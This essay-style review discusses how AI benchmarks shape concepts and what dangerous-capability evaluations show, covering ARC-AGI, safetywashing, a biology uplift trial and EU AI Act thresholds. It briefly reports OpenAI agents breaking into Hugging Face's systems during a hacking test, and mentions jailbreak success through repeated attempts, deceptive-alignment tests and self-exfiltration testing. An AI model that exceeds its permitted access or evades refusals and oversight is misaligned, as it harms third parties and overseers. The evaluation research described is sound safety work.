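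It can be hard to tell from real work which effect has occurred. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compared the changes that programmers submitted in the week before a newer model's release with those they submitted in the week after, when they had switched to it. The newer models had higher benchmark scores, but maintainers did not accept a larger share of the changes. The researchers suspect that the benchmarks failed to represent real work. They also suggest that the older models could already do what programmers were asking for, in which case the newer ones may have been more capable but the tasks didn't require it. The share of accepted changes is only a rough measure of productivity, and two other studies found gains from better models.

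Branford and Kraft offer toxic language as a case of a concept changing its meaning. Researchers commonly test for it with a benchmark called RealToxicityPrompts, which relies on an automatic scoring service, Perspective API. Branford and Kraft say that this has become the accepted standard for what counts as toxic, despite its biases. Researchers clearly depend on the service, but the evidence that the word "toxic" has changed its meaning is weaker, since critics can still say that the service misjudges a sentence. The service is also due to close, and researchers will need some idea of toxicity other than its scores to choose a replacement.

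### Patients, law schools and option prices

Sociologists and philosophers were studying feedback from measurement long before AI benchmarks became important. The philosopher Ian Hacking studied how people react to the labels experts give them, and multiple personality was one of his main examples. The diagnosis had been rare for decades when some American psychiatrists took it up again around 1970. At first a typical patient had two or three personalities. Within about ten years, by Hacking's account, the average was 17, and psychiatrists had revised their description of the disorder to fit. He called this a looping effect, in which the label changed the patients and the changed patients altered the label. We can't tell from the numbers alone how much of the change was in the patients and how much was in what doctors looked for.

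Hacking contrasted people with quarks, which behave the same way whatever physicists call them. In AI, the loop works mainly through developers, because they have reputations to protect and language models don't.

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder (2007) found signs of all three effects in American law schools, which the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year. They interviewed more than a hundred administrators and teachers. Some schools gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs, which raised the employment figures without improving anyone's prospects. Many moved scholarship money towards applicants with high scores on the admission test. Those schools did get students with higher scores, but at the expense of applicants who needed the money more.

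The evidence that rankings changed the meaning of what they measured concerns reputation. Part of a law school's rank came from a survey in which lawyers and academics rated nearly 200 schools, most of which they hardly knew. Espeland and Sauder argue that respondents relied on what they remembered of earlier rankings, so the ranking partly measured its own past results. Yet many of the people they interviewed disliked the rankings and could explain their flaws. They had reorganised their schools around rank without accepting it as the definition of a good school.

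In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes a formula that became more accurate because people used it. The economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published the formula in 1973 to calculate what an option should cost. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. Traders can look up every input to the formula except the share's volatility, which is how much its price will swing. They can also work backwards from an option's market price to the volatility it implies. If the formula is right, options on the same share that expire on the same day should all imply the same volatility, whatever their fixed prices.

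Option prices in Chicago fitted the formula rather poorly at first. Traders then began to carry sheets of the formula's prices onto the floor, buying options priced below those figures and selling options priced above them. This pushed market prices towards the formula's, and within a few years the fit was very good. The fit got worse after the stock market crash of October 1987. Since then, options that protect against a large fall have generally cost more than the formula's price.

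Traders' use of the formula isn't the only possible explanation for the years when it matched prices well. Trading also became cheaper and borrowing easier, which made the formula's assumptions more realistic, as MacKenzie acknowledges. A measure can evidently still influence how people talk after it has stopped changing what it measures. Traders still quote options by their implied volatility, although they no longer believe the assumptions behind it.

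### The evaluation trap

In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) argues that benchmarks change the concepts of AI research as well as its models. In his account, researchers first treat success on a benchmark as proof of a broader capability. Developers then optimise for the benchmark, because a higher score counts as more of the capability. Over time, researchers redefine the capability around what the benchmark can measure, leaving out whatever was hard to test, and judge the next systems by the new definition. He argues that people in the field don't notice the loss because scores keep rising, and that they respond to a system's failures with more data and training.

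He contrasts this with Goodhart's law, which assumes that the target stays fixed while the measure stops tracking it. Pupils drilled for a reading test may read no better than before, but everyone still knows what reading is. In the evaluation trap, the target changes to match the measure, so there is no gap between them to find. If he is right, this would be harder to detect than cheating. New questions would expose a model that had memorised the old ones, but they would rest on the same assumptions about what the capability is.

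Kalaitzidis proposes that researchers carry out an audit before building a benchmark. The auditor states the claimed capability, identifies the theories behind it, and works out what a system would need, according to those theories, to have the capability. The auditor then checks whether the test could distinguish such a system from one that gets the same results in another way.

Kalaitzidis's one worked example is a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for systems that learn autonomously. They suggest counting the trials a system needs to learn a new task, compared with people, and the hours of exposure it needs to learn a language as well as a child. They also draw on cybernetics, a 1940s theory in which a learner acts on its surroundings and corrects itself based on the results. Kalaitzidis objects that counting trials can't show whether a system learns this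 way or has already seen enough similar tasks in training. He would cut off the feedback and see whether learning suffers, perhaps in an open-ended video game, though he warns that such games could become targets too. Someone who defines learning as improving with practice, by any mechanism, could reasonably reply that this tests for cybernetics rather than learning. Kalaitzidis accepts that his audit works only for capabilities that people define by their mechanism.

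The audit finds a real mismatch between a theory and a test, but it is poor evidence for the trap. The tests had only been proposed, so the audit can't show developers optimising for them or a concept changing as a result. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik are also awkward examples of researchers who can't see what their field has lost, since they complain that current models learn essentially nothing after release.

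The rest of the case is conceptual. Kalaitzidis says that people should reject his method if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in truly new conditions just as well as tests built from his audit. That comparison would test the audit fairly, but it would not show whether benchmarks change what words mean. To find that out, researchers would need dated evidence of how people use the words. They could compare definitions of "reasoning" in papers from before and after a benchmark became popular, and check whether the later ones leave out what the benchmark doesn't measure. They could also describe two imaginary systems to engineers every year, one that scores well but fails at ordinary work and one that scores badly but does ordinary work well, and ask which reasons better. If the trap is real, opinion should shift towards the high scorer, especially among the people who use the benchmark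 most.

History better supports the weaker claim that benchmarks influence what gets built. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) recall in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that around 2000, support vector machines, a rival method, looked stronger than neural networks on the benchmarks of the time. Researchers shifted their attention to support vector machines, although neural networks later became the basis of modern AI. In machine translation, statistical systems dominated long after researchers had first tried neural ones.

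But neural translation eventually won on benchmarks too, once computers, data and training methods had improved enough. The benchmarks may have delayed it, as Lotfi and colleagues suggest, but they did show its success when it came. It would also be hard to argue that "a good translation" had come to mean whatever statistical systems produced.

### What model builders report

Announcements of new models can show how the meaning of a benchmark changes, because companies use them to tell the public what each benchmark tests. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, and together they mentioned 231 different ones. The researchers compared each company's description of a benchmark with what the benchmark's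 creators said it measured. One researcher sorted the benchmarks into categories, and the others reviewed the results.

The announcements had few benchmarks in common. Of the benchmarks, 63.2% were reported by only one developer and 38.5% for only one model. The most popular, a set of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular in 16.0%. Some of this variety is harmless, because the study covers systems that make images, sound or video as well as text, and these need different tests.

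AI companies label the same benchmark inconsistently. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, and its makers describe it as one, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it as a test of coding. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes filed it under reasoning. xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba at various times put it under instructions, "post-training" or "text". Baack and colleagues found similar inconsistencies across all the benchmarks.

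They conclude that companies use benchmarks largely to tell a story of progress. This is also evidence against the idea that benchmarks change the meaning of "coding", at least for LiveCodeBench. If LiveCodeBench had come to define the word, companies would presumably label it "coding" consistently, but in practice they can choose the label after seeing the score.

"Reasoning" may be more vulnerable, because it was less clearly defined to begin with. Baack and colleagues read the papers that introduced five of the most popular benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. All five papers separate reasoning from knowledge, but none explains the difference. Two of the benchmarks, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, use questions that people can't answer with a simple web search, to try to make models reason. But information can be hard to find without being hard to reason about, such as the middle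 name of an obscure eighteenth-century clerk.

These benchmarks also lean heavily towards science. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, and the popular "Diamond" version of GPQA consists entirely of chemistry, physics and biology questions. People who learn what "AI reasoning" means from such scores might well come to associate it mainly with science. The study can't show whether they have, because it covers one year and records what companies wrote, not what readers understood.

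Companies seem to keep using a benchmark even after errors are found in it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it reviewed in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark came after the report. Companies are quicker to drop a test that has become too easy. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), recent models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without a reported score on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge on which several models had passed 90%. A company may also leave out a result because the test is expensive or the score is unflattering. People still discuss how much a model knows, but they now cite other tests.

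### Did "intelligence" change with ARC-AGI?

ARC-AGI started from an explicit definition of intelligence, which makes it easier to see whether the concept has since changed. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Under this definition, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the first ARC-AGI as an initial attempt to measure intelligence in this sense. Two more versions have followed.

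| Version | What the test-taker does | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Works out, usually from two or three examples, the rule that turns one coloured grid into another | About 20% for the winner of a 2020 competition; 53.5% in 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, but with rules that combine several steps; a task takes people about 300 seconds, up from 30 | 24% for the winner of the 2025 competition; 54% for a commercial model in a special harness |
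| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Plays an unfamiliar game without knowing the rules or the goal | At most 0.5% for leading models at its release |

Chollet and colleagues believe that developers have overfitted recent models to the grid puzzles, by accident or on purpose. When they tested Google's Gemini 3, it wrote in its reasoning that the number 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta. This is the standard ARC-AGI colour code, which the test instructions did not mention. The ARC Prize Foundation describes how a developer could have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, millions of times. The tasks used for official scores are private, but they resemble the public ones, so this training would probably raise a model's official score.

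A model trained this way could solve puzzles it had never seen, so its skill would be real, though narrow. By Chollet's definition, its success would still be weak evidence of intelligence, because the model would have needed an enormous amount of practice.

The concept of intelligence behind the benchmark has arguably changed. Chollet and colleagues say that the games in ARC-AGI-3 require new capabilities, including exploration, memory and goal acquisition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, points out that the 2019 definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, calls ARC-AGI-3 a "fundamental reconceptualization" of how to evaluate intelligence. The people who run the benchmark also control its revisions, and they look for tasks that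 current models can't do. The ARC Prize Foundation says that the series measures the gap between AI and human-level general intelligence, and that this gap is "definitionally a moving target". A sceptic could conclude that "intelligence" here means whatever machines still can't do.

Against this, one can argue that the concept stayed the same and the tests improved. The same survey says that every version kept its core focus on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Chollet's definition even gives a reason to expect replacements. If intelligence means learning efficiently to do things nobody prepared for, any published puzzle format becomes a worse test of it as developers learn to prepare. Bridgman had to build new gauges when the old ones failed at high pressures, and he was still trying to measure pressure. (His own strict theory would have made each gauge a new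 concept.)

The scoring has also moved closer to the definition. Competitions on the grid puzzles ranked systems by how many they solved, although the organisers also reported costs. ARC-AGI-3 also counts the actions a system takes, so efficiency is now part of the score. Using actions as the measure is still debatable, because a model may reason for any length of time between moves. The ARC Prize Foundation calls its decision to reduce all resources to actions "opinionated".

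On balance, the evidence suggests that the concept of intelligence stayed fixed while the tests improved. The gap between AI and people can shrink or grow without changing what intelligence means, just as the distance between two runners can change without changing the length of a metre. Goal-setting is the exception. A system might learn very efficiently once told what to aim for, and so count as intelligent under the 2019 definition, yet fail the games in the 2026 test because it never worked out the goal.

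In December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. No single benchmark could define AGI on this view, because designers would respond to a perfect score by looking for another such task. ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra an AGI, even after it scored 99.9% in one harness, is consistent with this criterion. The criterion's weakness is that designers might fail to create such tasks simply because they lack ideas.

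"Intelligence" hasn't come to mean an ARC-AGI score, as people's response to small systems that do well shows most clearly. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Far larger language models still do poorly on that test when they can't reason at length before answering. If the score defined intelligence, the tiny network would be more intelligent than those models. Chollet and colleagues gave first prize to the paper about the network, and praised it for showing how small a network can be and still solve these puzzles.

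## What evaluations of dangerous capabilities measure

Companies use dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Mistakes in these tests are more serious than overrating a tiny network because it solves grid puzzles, which does little harm. The harm these evaluations are meant to warn about also depends on much more than the model.

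### Danger depends on more than the model

Most tests of dangerous capabilities examine only the AI system. The harm it could cause also depends on who uses it or what it can control, and on the defences it meets.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Code of Practice accompanying the European Union's AI Act separates what a model can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities). The code also recognises "affordances", which depend on both the model and the setting in which people use it.

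An invented example shows how much the setting matters. Suppose a model writes a working attack for 60% of the software flaws in a test. Each attacker then uses the model against one company, and an attack can succeed only if the company hasn't repaired the flaw. The expected number of break-ins is *number of attackers × share of companies with the flaw × chance of a working attack*. Without the model, novices could write a working attack 20% of the time and experts 50%.

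| Attackers and targets | Break-ins with the model | Break-ins without it | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 novices, half of the companies have the flaw | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 experts, half of the companies have the flaw | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 100 novices, a tenth of the companies have the flaw | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 1,000 novices, a tenth of the companies have the flaw | 60 | 20 | 40 |

The model's test score is 60% in every row. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than without it, and it is large for the novices and small for the experts. All the novices have the same uplift, but the model adds anywhere from 4 to 40 break-ins, so uplift doesn't determine the harm either.

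Anyone who concludes from a test result that a model is dangerous, or safe, therefore relies on a further premise.

| Result | Conclusion | Premise it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores high on hazardous knowledge | It is dangerous | Attackers mainly lack knowledge, they can get it out of the model, and defences won't stop them |
| The model scores low | It is safe | The test drew out the model's best work and covered every route to harm, and users can't make up for what the model lacks |
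| The model refuses harmful requests | Attackers will get no help | Nobody will find a wording that works or train the refusals away |
| People in a trial do no better with AI | AI adds nothing to the danger | The trial was large enough, and its participants and models resemble the ones to worry about |
| Nobody is known to have caused such harm with AI | Nobody will | People have tried, others would have noticed, and future models will resemble past ones |

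The premise about refusals is especially doubtful, because an attacker can try more than once. A trick that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of working at least once in 100 independent tries. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) points out that measured success rates depend on how many attempts the testers allow, and that this number varies between AI companies.

Users may also be able to change the model. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refuses or steers away from 88.9% of harmful requests. But that figure describes only the version that the company tested. Beam is an open-weight model, so people can download it and train it further.

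### What a model knows about biology

In biology, the easiest evidence to gather comes from asking models questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, March 2024) introduced about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. WMDP stands for "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy". Publishing a list of the most dangerous facts would help attackers, so the benchmark leaves out sensitive material and asks about related topics instead. A good score shows that a model knows the related material, but is only indirect evidence that it knows anything more dangerous.

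Li and colleagues think that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the necessary steps. The inference from a low score is sensible for a model working from memory but weaker for one that can search the web, because that model can look up what it doesn't know. Li and colleagues say that some of the biology they cover is easy to find online, so a high score also doesn't show how much the model adds to what an attacker could already find.

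The Virology Capabilities Test followed in 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a test of factual knowledge and short tasks, with questions that experts wrote in technical language. Leading models have outperformed human experts on biology tests of this sort, but written answers show only part of what an expert can do in a laboratory.

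### A trial with beginners

Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial to see whether AI helps beginners do the practical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to carry out five tasks without human guidance. Together, the tasks stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 77 participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block harmful requests. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

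The main question was how many people would complete all three tasks in the core sequence. Four people with AI did (5.2%), and five without it (6.6%).

The AI group seemed to do somewhat better on individual tasks. Its success rate was higher on four of the five, though no difference was statistically significant. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. People with AI also tended to get further before they got stuck. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step.

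Because so few people had finished, the researchers used a statistical model to pool the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, or it may have more than doubled it, although the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

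### How high scores and a weak effect can both be right

A model can answer most questions on a knowledge test correctly and still make little difference to whether a beginner finishes the task. Hong and colleagues chose these models partly for their high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, and their results don't show that the knowledge tests were inaccurate.

Suppose a project has four stages, and a beginner has a 50% chance of getting through each. The chance of finishing is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Suppose AI raises the chance to 90% at one stage, where the main obstacle is missing knowledge, and has no effect on the others. The chance of finishing rises to 0.9 × 0.5³, or about 11%. With 77 people in each group, about nine would finish with AI and five without it. Random variation could easily produce a difference of that size or hide a real one.

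Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is better than text at showing what to do with one's hands. Beginners also struggled to get good answers from the models. On the task that required the most specific technical advice, the models often gave wrong details, which a beginner would have trouble noticing. An expert could have caught the errors and asked better questions, so the same model may help experts more than beginners, even though experts need it less.

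The participants may also have gotten less help from the models than they could have. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. However, people who used AI more did not do better on the cell-growing task, so simply using it more may not have helped.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were far lower, which left only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The estimate that AI multiplies success on a typical task by no more than about 2.6 comes from the later pooled analysis.

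The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of 2026. Participants had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days, and both are several releases behind GPT-6 Astra. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because newer systems built for biology make fewer mistakes and people are becoming better at using AI. The trial also tested individual beginners, not organised groups with some expertise. But it was easier than real life in that the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and broke the project into separate tasks.

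### What a lack of attacks can show

An actual attack would be the most direct evidence that AI had made biology more dangerous, but nobody wants to wait for one. A period without attacks is only weak evidence of safety. If the chance of an AI-assisted attack were 10% a year, the chance of three years passing without one would be 73%, compared with 97% if the annual chance were 1%. Three years without an attack are therefore only about a third more likely at the lower risk than at the higher one. A new model could also change the risk in the fourth year.

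Even when an attack happens, investigators may not learn whether the attacker used AI or would have succeeded without it. A trial can test whether AI helps people succeed by comparing those who have it with those who don't, but only on harmless stand-in tasks. So the evidence closest to the harm is the scarcest, and companies have many test scores but few trial results.

### Which hazards get a test

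If nobody tests for a hazard, there is no score to report, and people can easily take the missing score as reassurance. Prandi and colleagues looked for such gaps in 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam. They used a language model to sort the questions by the 13 capabilities and nine propensities listed in the Code of Practice, after checking its labels against experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions.

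They found no question that tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or do AI research on its own. Only 17 questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 31 concerned cyberattacks. More than 100,000 counted as tests of hallucination, the tendency to present false information as fact.

The large numbers are as easy to misread as the zeros. Most of the hallucination questions came from MMLU, because the study treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. The 813 questions on whether a model's aims fit human values mostly asked about ethical theories, so a model could answer all of them correctly and still ignore its instructions.

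The zeros also apply only to these six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues mostly chose benchmarks that leading developers often report, and they acknowledge that companies also use specialised and confidential tests. The six did not include WMDP, which had already been public for over a year and had about 4,000 questions on the hazards for which the study counted 48. Li and colleagues mentioned in 2024 that developers were privately testing whether models could hack well enough to copy themselves out of the company's computers. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) repeats the finding as though it covered every public benchmark.

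Developers had begun to report on some of the missing hazards before the study appeared. In July 2025, Google's report *Gemini 2.5* included tests of machine-learning research and of "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The model's average result on the research tasks was below the human baseline, but in two cases its best attempt beat the best expert solution. The best attempt may matter more than the average for judging danger, provided someone can run the model many times and recognise the good attempt.

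More recently, Reflection AI gave loss of control its own section in its report on Beam, alongside biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The catalogue *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) lists 195 safety benchmarks published since 2018. The gap is therefore smaller than it appears from the zeros, but a test named after a hazard may still cover very little of it. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 210 safety benchmarks that found recurring gaps between the behaviour tested and the risks people inferred from it.

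### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A model's score on a safety test may reflect its general capability rather than its safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used a dozen ordinary benchmarks to give 26 chat models a general capability score, then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark followed that score. The table shows some of the results. Every safety test is scored so that a higher number means a safer model.

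| Safety test | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, where the text gives the answer | It isn't biased | 0.77 |
| BBQ, where the text leaves the answer open | It isn't biased | −0.37 |
| Tricks that people wrote to get past refusals | It resists them | −0.31 |
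| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology questions | It lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. By this standard, about half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. A company could train a larger model, get a better score on one of these benchmarks, and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

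A property can still be valuable despite a high correlation. If larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users benefit. But the improvement would have come without any work on safety, and it isn't evidence about hazards that grow with capability, such as knowledge useful for weapons. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a test is good, since a test that gave random results would also have one.

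Sometimes the scoring formula causes the problem. A model is well calibrated if it is right as often as it claims to be, for example on 70% of the questions where it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose two perfectly calibrated models answer yes-or-no questions, one always with 95% confidence and the other always with 60%. Their Brier scores are 0.0475 (0.95 × 0.05) and 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4), so the second model's score is about five times as high even though the two are equally well calibrated. Ren and colleagues found that, across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, compared with 0.201 for a measure that isolates calibration.

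Unlike on most of these tests, models that know more look less safe on WMDP. A company therefore can't improve its WMDP result just by training a larger model, and Ren and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is not prone to safetywashing. But the same figure suggests that WMDP mostly measures a model's general knowledge. If that were all it measured, a developer couldn't lower the score without making the model worse at everything else.

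Experiments suggest that hazardous knowledge can be partly separated from a model's other knowledge. "Unlearning" methods remove selected knowledge from a trained model. One developed by Li and colleagues lowered WMDP scores while mostly preserving performance on MMLU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses WMDP to compare such methods, and reports a new one that lowers WMDP scores further than an earlier method while keeping slightly more general knowledge. These experiments are a better test of whether the two kinds of knowledge are separate than comparisons of unmodified models, because they deliberately change one kind.

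Later work complicates the 2024 finding. Wang and colleagues examined four benchmarks for AI agents, systems that act through tools. In one of them, R-Judge, models read records of an agent's actions and judge whether each is unsafe. Models' scores for avoiding false alarms had a correlation of only 0.16 with their MMLU scores. When the scores also gave credit for catching unsafe records, the correlation rose to 0.71, although the models and their answers were the same. Whether a safety benchmark appears to measure capability can therefore depend on how its results are summarized.

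A worse fault of the official R-Judge score is that a program that always answers "unsafe" would outscore five of the 21 real models. The score combines the share of unsafe records that a model flags with the share of its warnings that are correct, and does not directly count the safe records the model correctly recognises. If a share *p* of the records is unsafe, the program scores *2p/(1 + p)*. In R-Judge *p* is 52.7%, so the program scores 0.690.

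Another of the benchmarks, AgentHarm, gives agents harmful tasks and scores safety as one minus the share of the work they complete. A model that tries to do harm and fails therefore scores the same as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the highest safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm, yet on R-Judge it classified only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. Wang and colleagues object to using either score alone to measure a model's general safety.

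*Frontier Lag* (2026) uses the safetywashing study as a template for checking claims about capability in applied fields. It proposes that researchers report which version of a model they tested and how they tried to draw out its abilities.

### Harm that no test looked for

A system can harm people through an ability that nobody has tested, so it can be dangerous without doing badly on a test of danger. This rules out the strongest version of the view that tests define danger, which says that a system is dangerous only if it does badly on such a test. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills in July, and the intrusion would have been just as real whatever score they received.

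A defender of the thesis could define "dangerous" as failing some possible test, including tests nobody has written yet, but would still need an idea of harm that doesn't come from the tests. Most possible tests, such as a count of a model's spelling mistakes, have nothing to do with danger. To pick out the relevant ones, people would have to know which results go with harm.

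## When a rule makes a test result decisive

People can know what danger is and still need an official threshold at which duties begin. Drink-driving laws set one. From December 2014 the limit in Scotland was 50 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, while in England it was still 80. A driver with 60 milligrams who crossed from England into Scotland therefore began to commit an offence, even though the amount of alcohol in their blood had not changed.

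The philosopher John Searle described rules of this kind with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". Here X is driving with more than 50 milligrams, Y is an offence and C is Scotland. Y is a status that brings rights or duties X would not bring without the rule. Within its context, the rule defines Y. While the limit stood, nobody could discover that driving with 60 milligrams in Scotland was within the limit, although they could discover that a particular driver with 60 milligrams was steering perfectly well. British law also has a separate offence of driving while unfit through drink, which covers people who are below the limit but not fit to drive.

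The criterion a rule uses determines which mistakes are possible. The drink-driving limit applies to alcohol in the blood, so a driver can object that the testing machine was faulty. If the offence were producing a reading above the limit, the driver would be guilty even if the machine was faulty. In AI rules, the criterion may be an amount of computation or a description of an attack. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic let a benchmark score alone decide the matter.

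### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models have "systemic risk". According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities". Benchmarks are one way to assess these capabilities, but the article doesn't specify a benchmark or a passing score. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also put a model in the class by its own decision.

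The Act defines "high-impact" capabilities by comparison with other models. According to its preamble, in the European Commission's *Recital 111*, they are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model can therefore stop meeting the definition without losing any ability, because newer models have surpassed it. And even if every leading model were harmless, the best of them would still have high-impact capabilities.

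Because such comparisons are hard to make, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A common rule of thumb estimates the main training run at six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would need 1.02 × 10²⁵ and fall within the presumption, though nobody supposes that the extra two trillion tokens would make it a threat to Europe.

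A company can contest the classification. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. With the notification, it may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The company must provide evidence, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the company may argue in particular that its model is well behind the most advanced ones.

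Suppose a company uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations on an inefficient training run and gets a mediocre model. Poor benchmark results would be its best argument that the model poses no systemic risk. Strong safeguards would not help that argument, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing systemic risk, not as a reason to say there is none. The model's legal class therefore depends on what it could do, however well the company guards it.

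If the Commission rejects the company's arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If it accepts them, the duties end when the company learns of the decision. A model can therefore belong to the class before any official has looked at it.

Designation by the Commission is different because the decision itself creates the status. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces them, starting with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of computation, and the kinds of input and output. The European Commission also mentions evaluations of capabilities, the number of users, and access to tools. The number of users isn't a capability, so two identical models could fall into different classes because one of them is popular. That makes sense if the law is meant to address the harm a model might do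 across a continent. A company with a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

Classification mostly leads to more testing. The company must evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. So companies usually have to run thorough evaluations because of how much computation they used to train the model, not because of an earlier test result.

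The 10²⁵ threshold survived the Act's first major revision. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains that the amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed duties for many high-risk systems but left the timetable for general-purpose models unchanged. The consolidated text of that date marks no change to Article 51. The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported from an internal note that reviewing the threshold was a priority for the year, while work on the systemic-risk criteria was not.

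### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's classes for cybersecurity come from its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, so the context C is the company itself. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

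This definition includes no score. Hacking tests provide evidence, but somebody has to judge how many systems are "many" and how much defence makes a system "hardened". Even "without human intervention" is open to interpretation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced that Astra had reached the level, said that the model could do such work "without a person guiding each step". A person who stepped in twice during a long attack would be intervening, but not guiding each step. OpenAI may only have been simplifying for the public, but if it applied the looser wording, it classified Astra under a slightly different rule.

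In February 2026 the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical, as a precaution. It later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High too. In August it said that Astra's preliminary results were too strong to rule out Critical. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reports that further evaluations had led the company to believe that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra was the first model it had placed at that level.

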